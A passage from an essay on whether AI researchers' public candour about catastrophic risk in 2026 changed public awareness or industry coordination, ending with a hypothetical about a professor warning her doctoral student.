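But much of the supposedly hidden belief was already public. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, notes that others had said much the same before. Hubinger mentioned his magic button in his 2023 reply to Leahy and Alfour, where he also pointed out that Amodei had given a public estimate of the risk and that the heads of the leading companies had signed a statement about extinction. The bigger change in 2026 was probably in how many people had heard it and knew that others had too, rather than in what insiders had disclosed. AI had also become far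 more capable, so candour alone can't explain the change.

The post had over 150 million views within about two days, according to Forlini (2026), who also thought it left people anxious without telling them what to do. Newport's title treats the researchers' frankness as a threat, and other critics accused the companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and attract rules that would protect them from competitors. People who had heard the same companies reassure them for years had some reason to be suspicious of the change.

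It is much harder to say whether candour produced any coordination. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reports that the United States and China had begun a dialogue on AI by 29 September, and that six AI companies had signed a White House accord by 13 October. Both came within five weeks of Coxon's post. But diplomats and companies usually need longer to prepare an agreement, so he may have had little to do with either.

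In a post of 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged people who prioritise safety to leave the leading AI companies. They could respond together only if they knew who else felt the same way, and they knew more about that after September than before. The post was also a recruiting message with an obvious motive.

Open agreement about a danger doesn't remove the incentive to race. More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. Yet in September 2026 Axios described the companies as going "full speed ahead" while practically begging for regulation or a global pause. Each feared that its rivals would overtake it if it slowed down. Coxon told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people at Anthropic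 justify continuing. Companies that admit their fears still need a way to check that the others have stopped. Leahy and Alfour were too optimistic if they thought honesty would bring about most of the coordination, although it is hard to see how companies could negotiate a halt while pretending not to want one.

### If Ana has to warn Ben

The same problems can arise between two people. Two years into Ben's doctorate, Ana sees frightening test results and raises her estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 50%. She asks her students to sign a public letter and turn down internships at the company responsible.

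If she gave Ben the full pitch, he knows what she believed at first, so he can see that something has changed and ask what. If she has never mentioned her fears, he can't tell whether she has learned something alarming or is only now admitting what she always thought, though he might still be impressed that such a restrained person is worried. If she told him she did the work because deployed systems fail, and he has since found out that this wasn't her reason, he will wonder whether she has again chosen the reason most likely to move him. If she told him her work had nothing to do with catastrophe, he would be wise to ask for the test results before giving up an internship.
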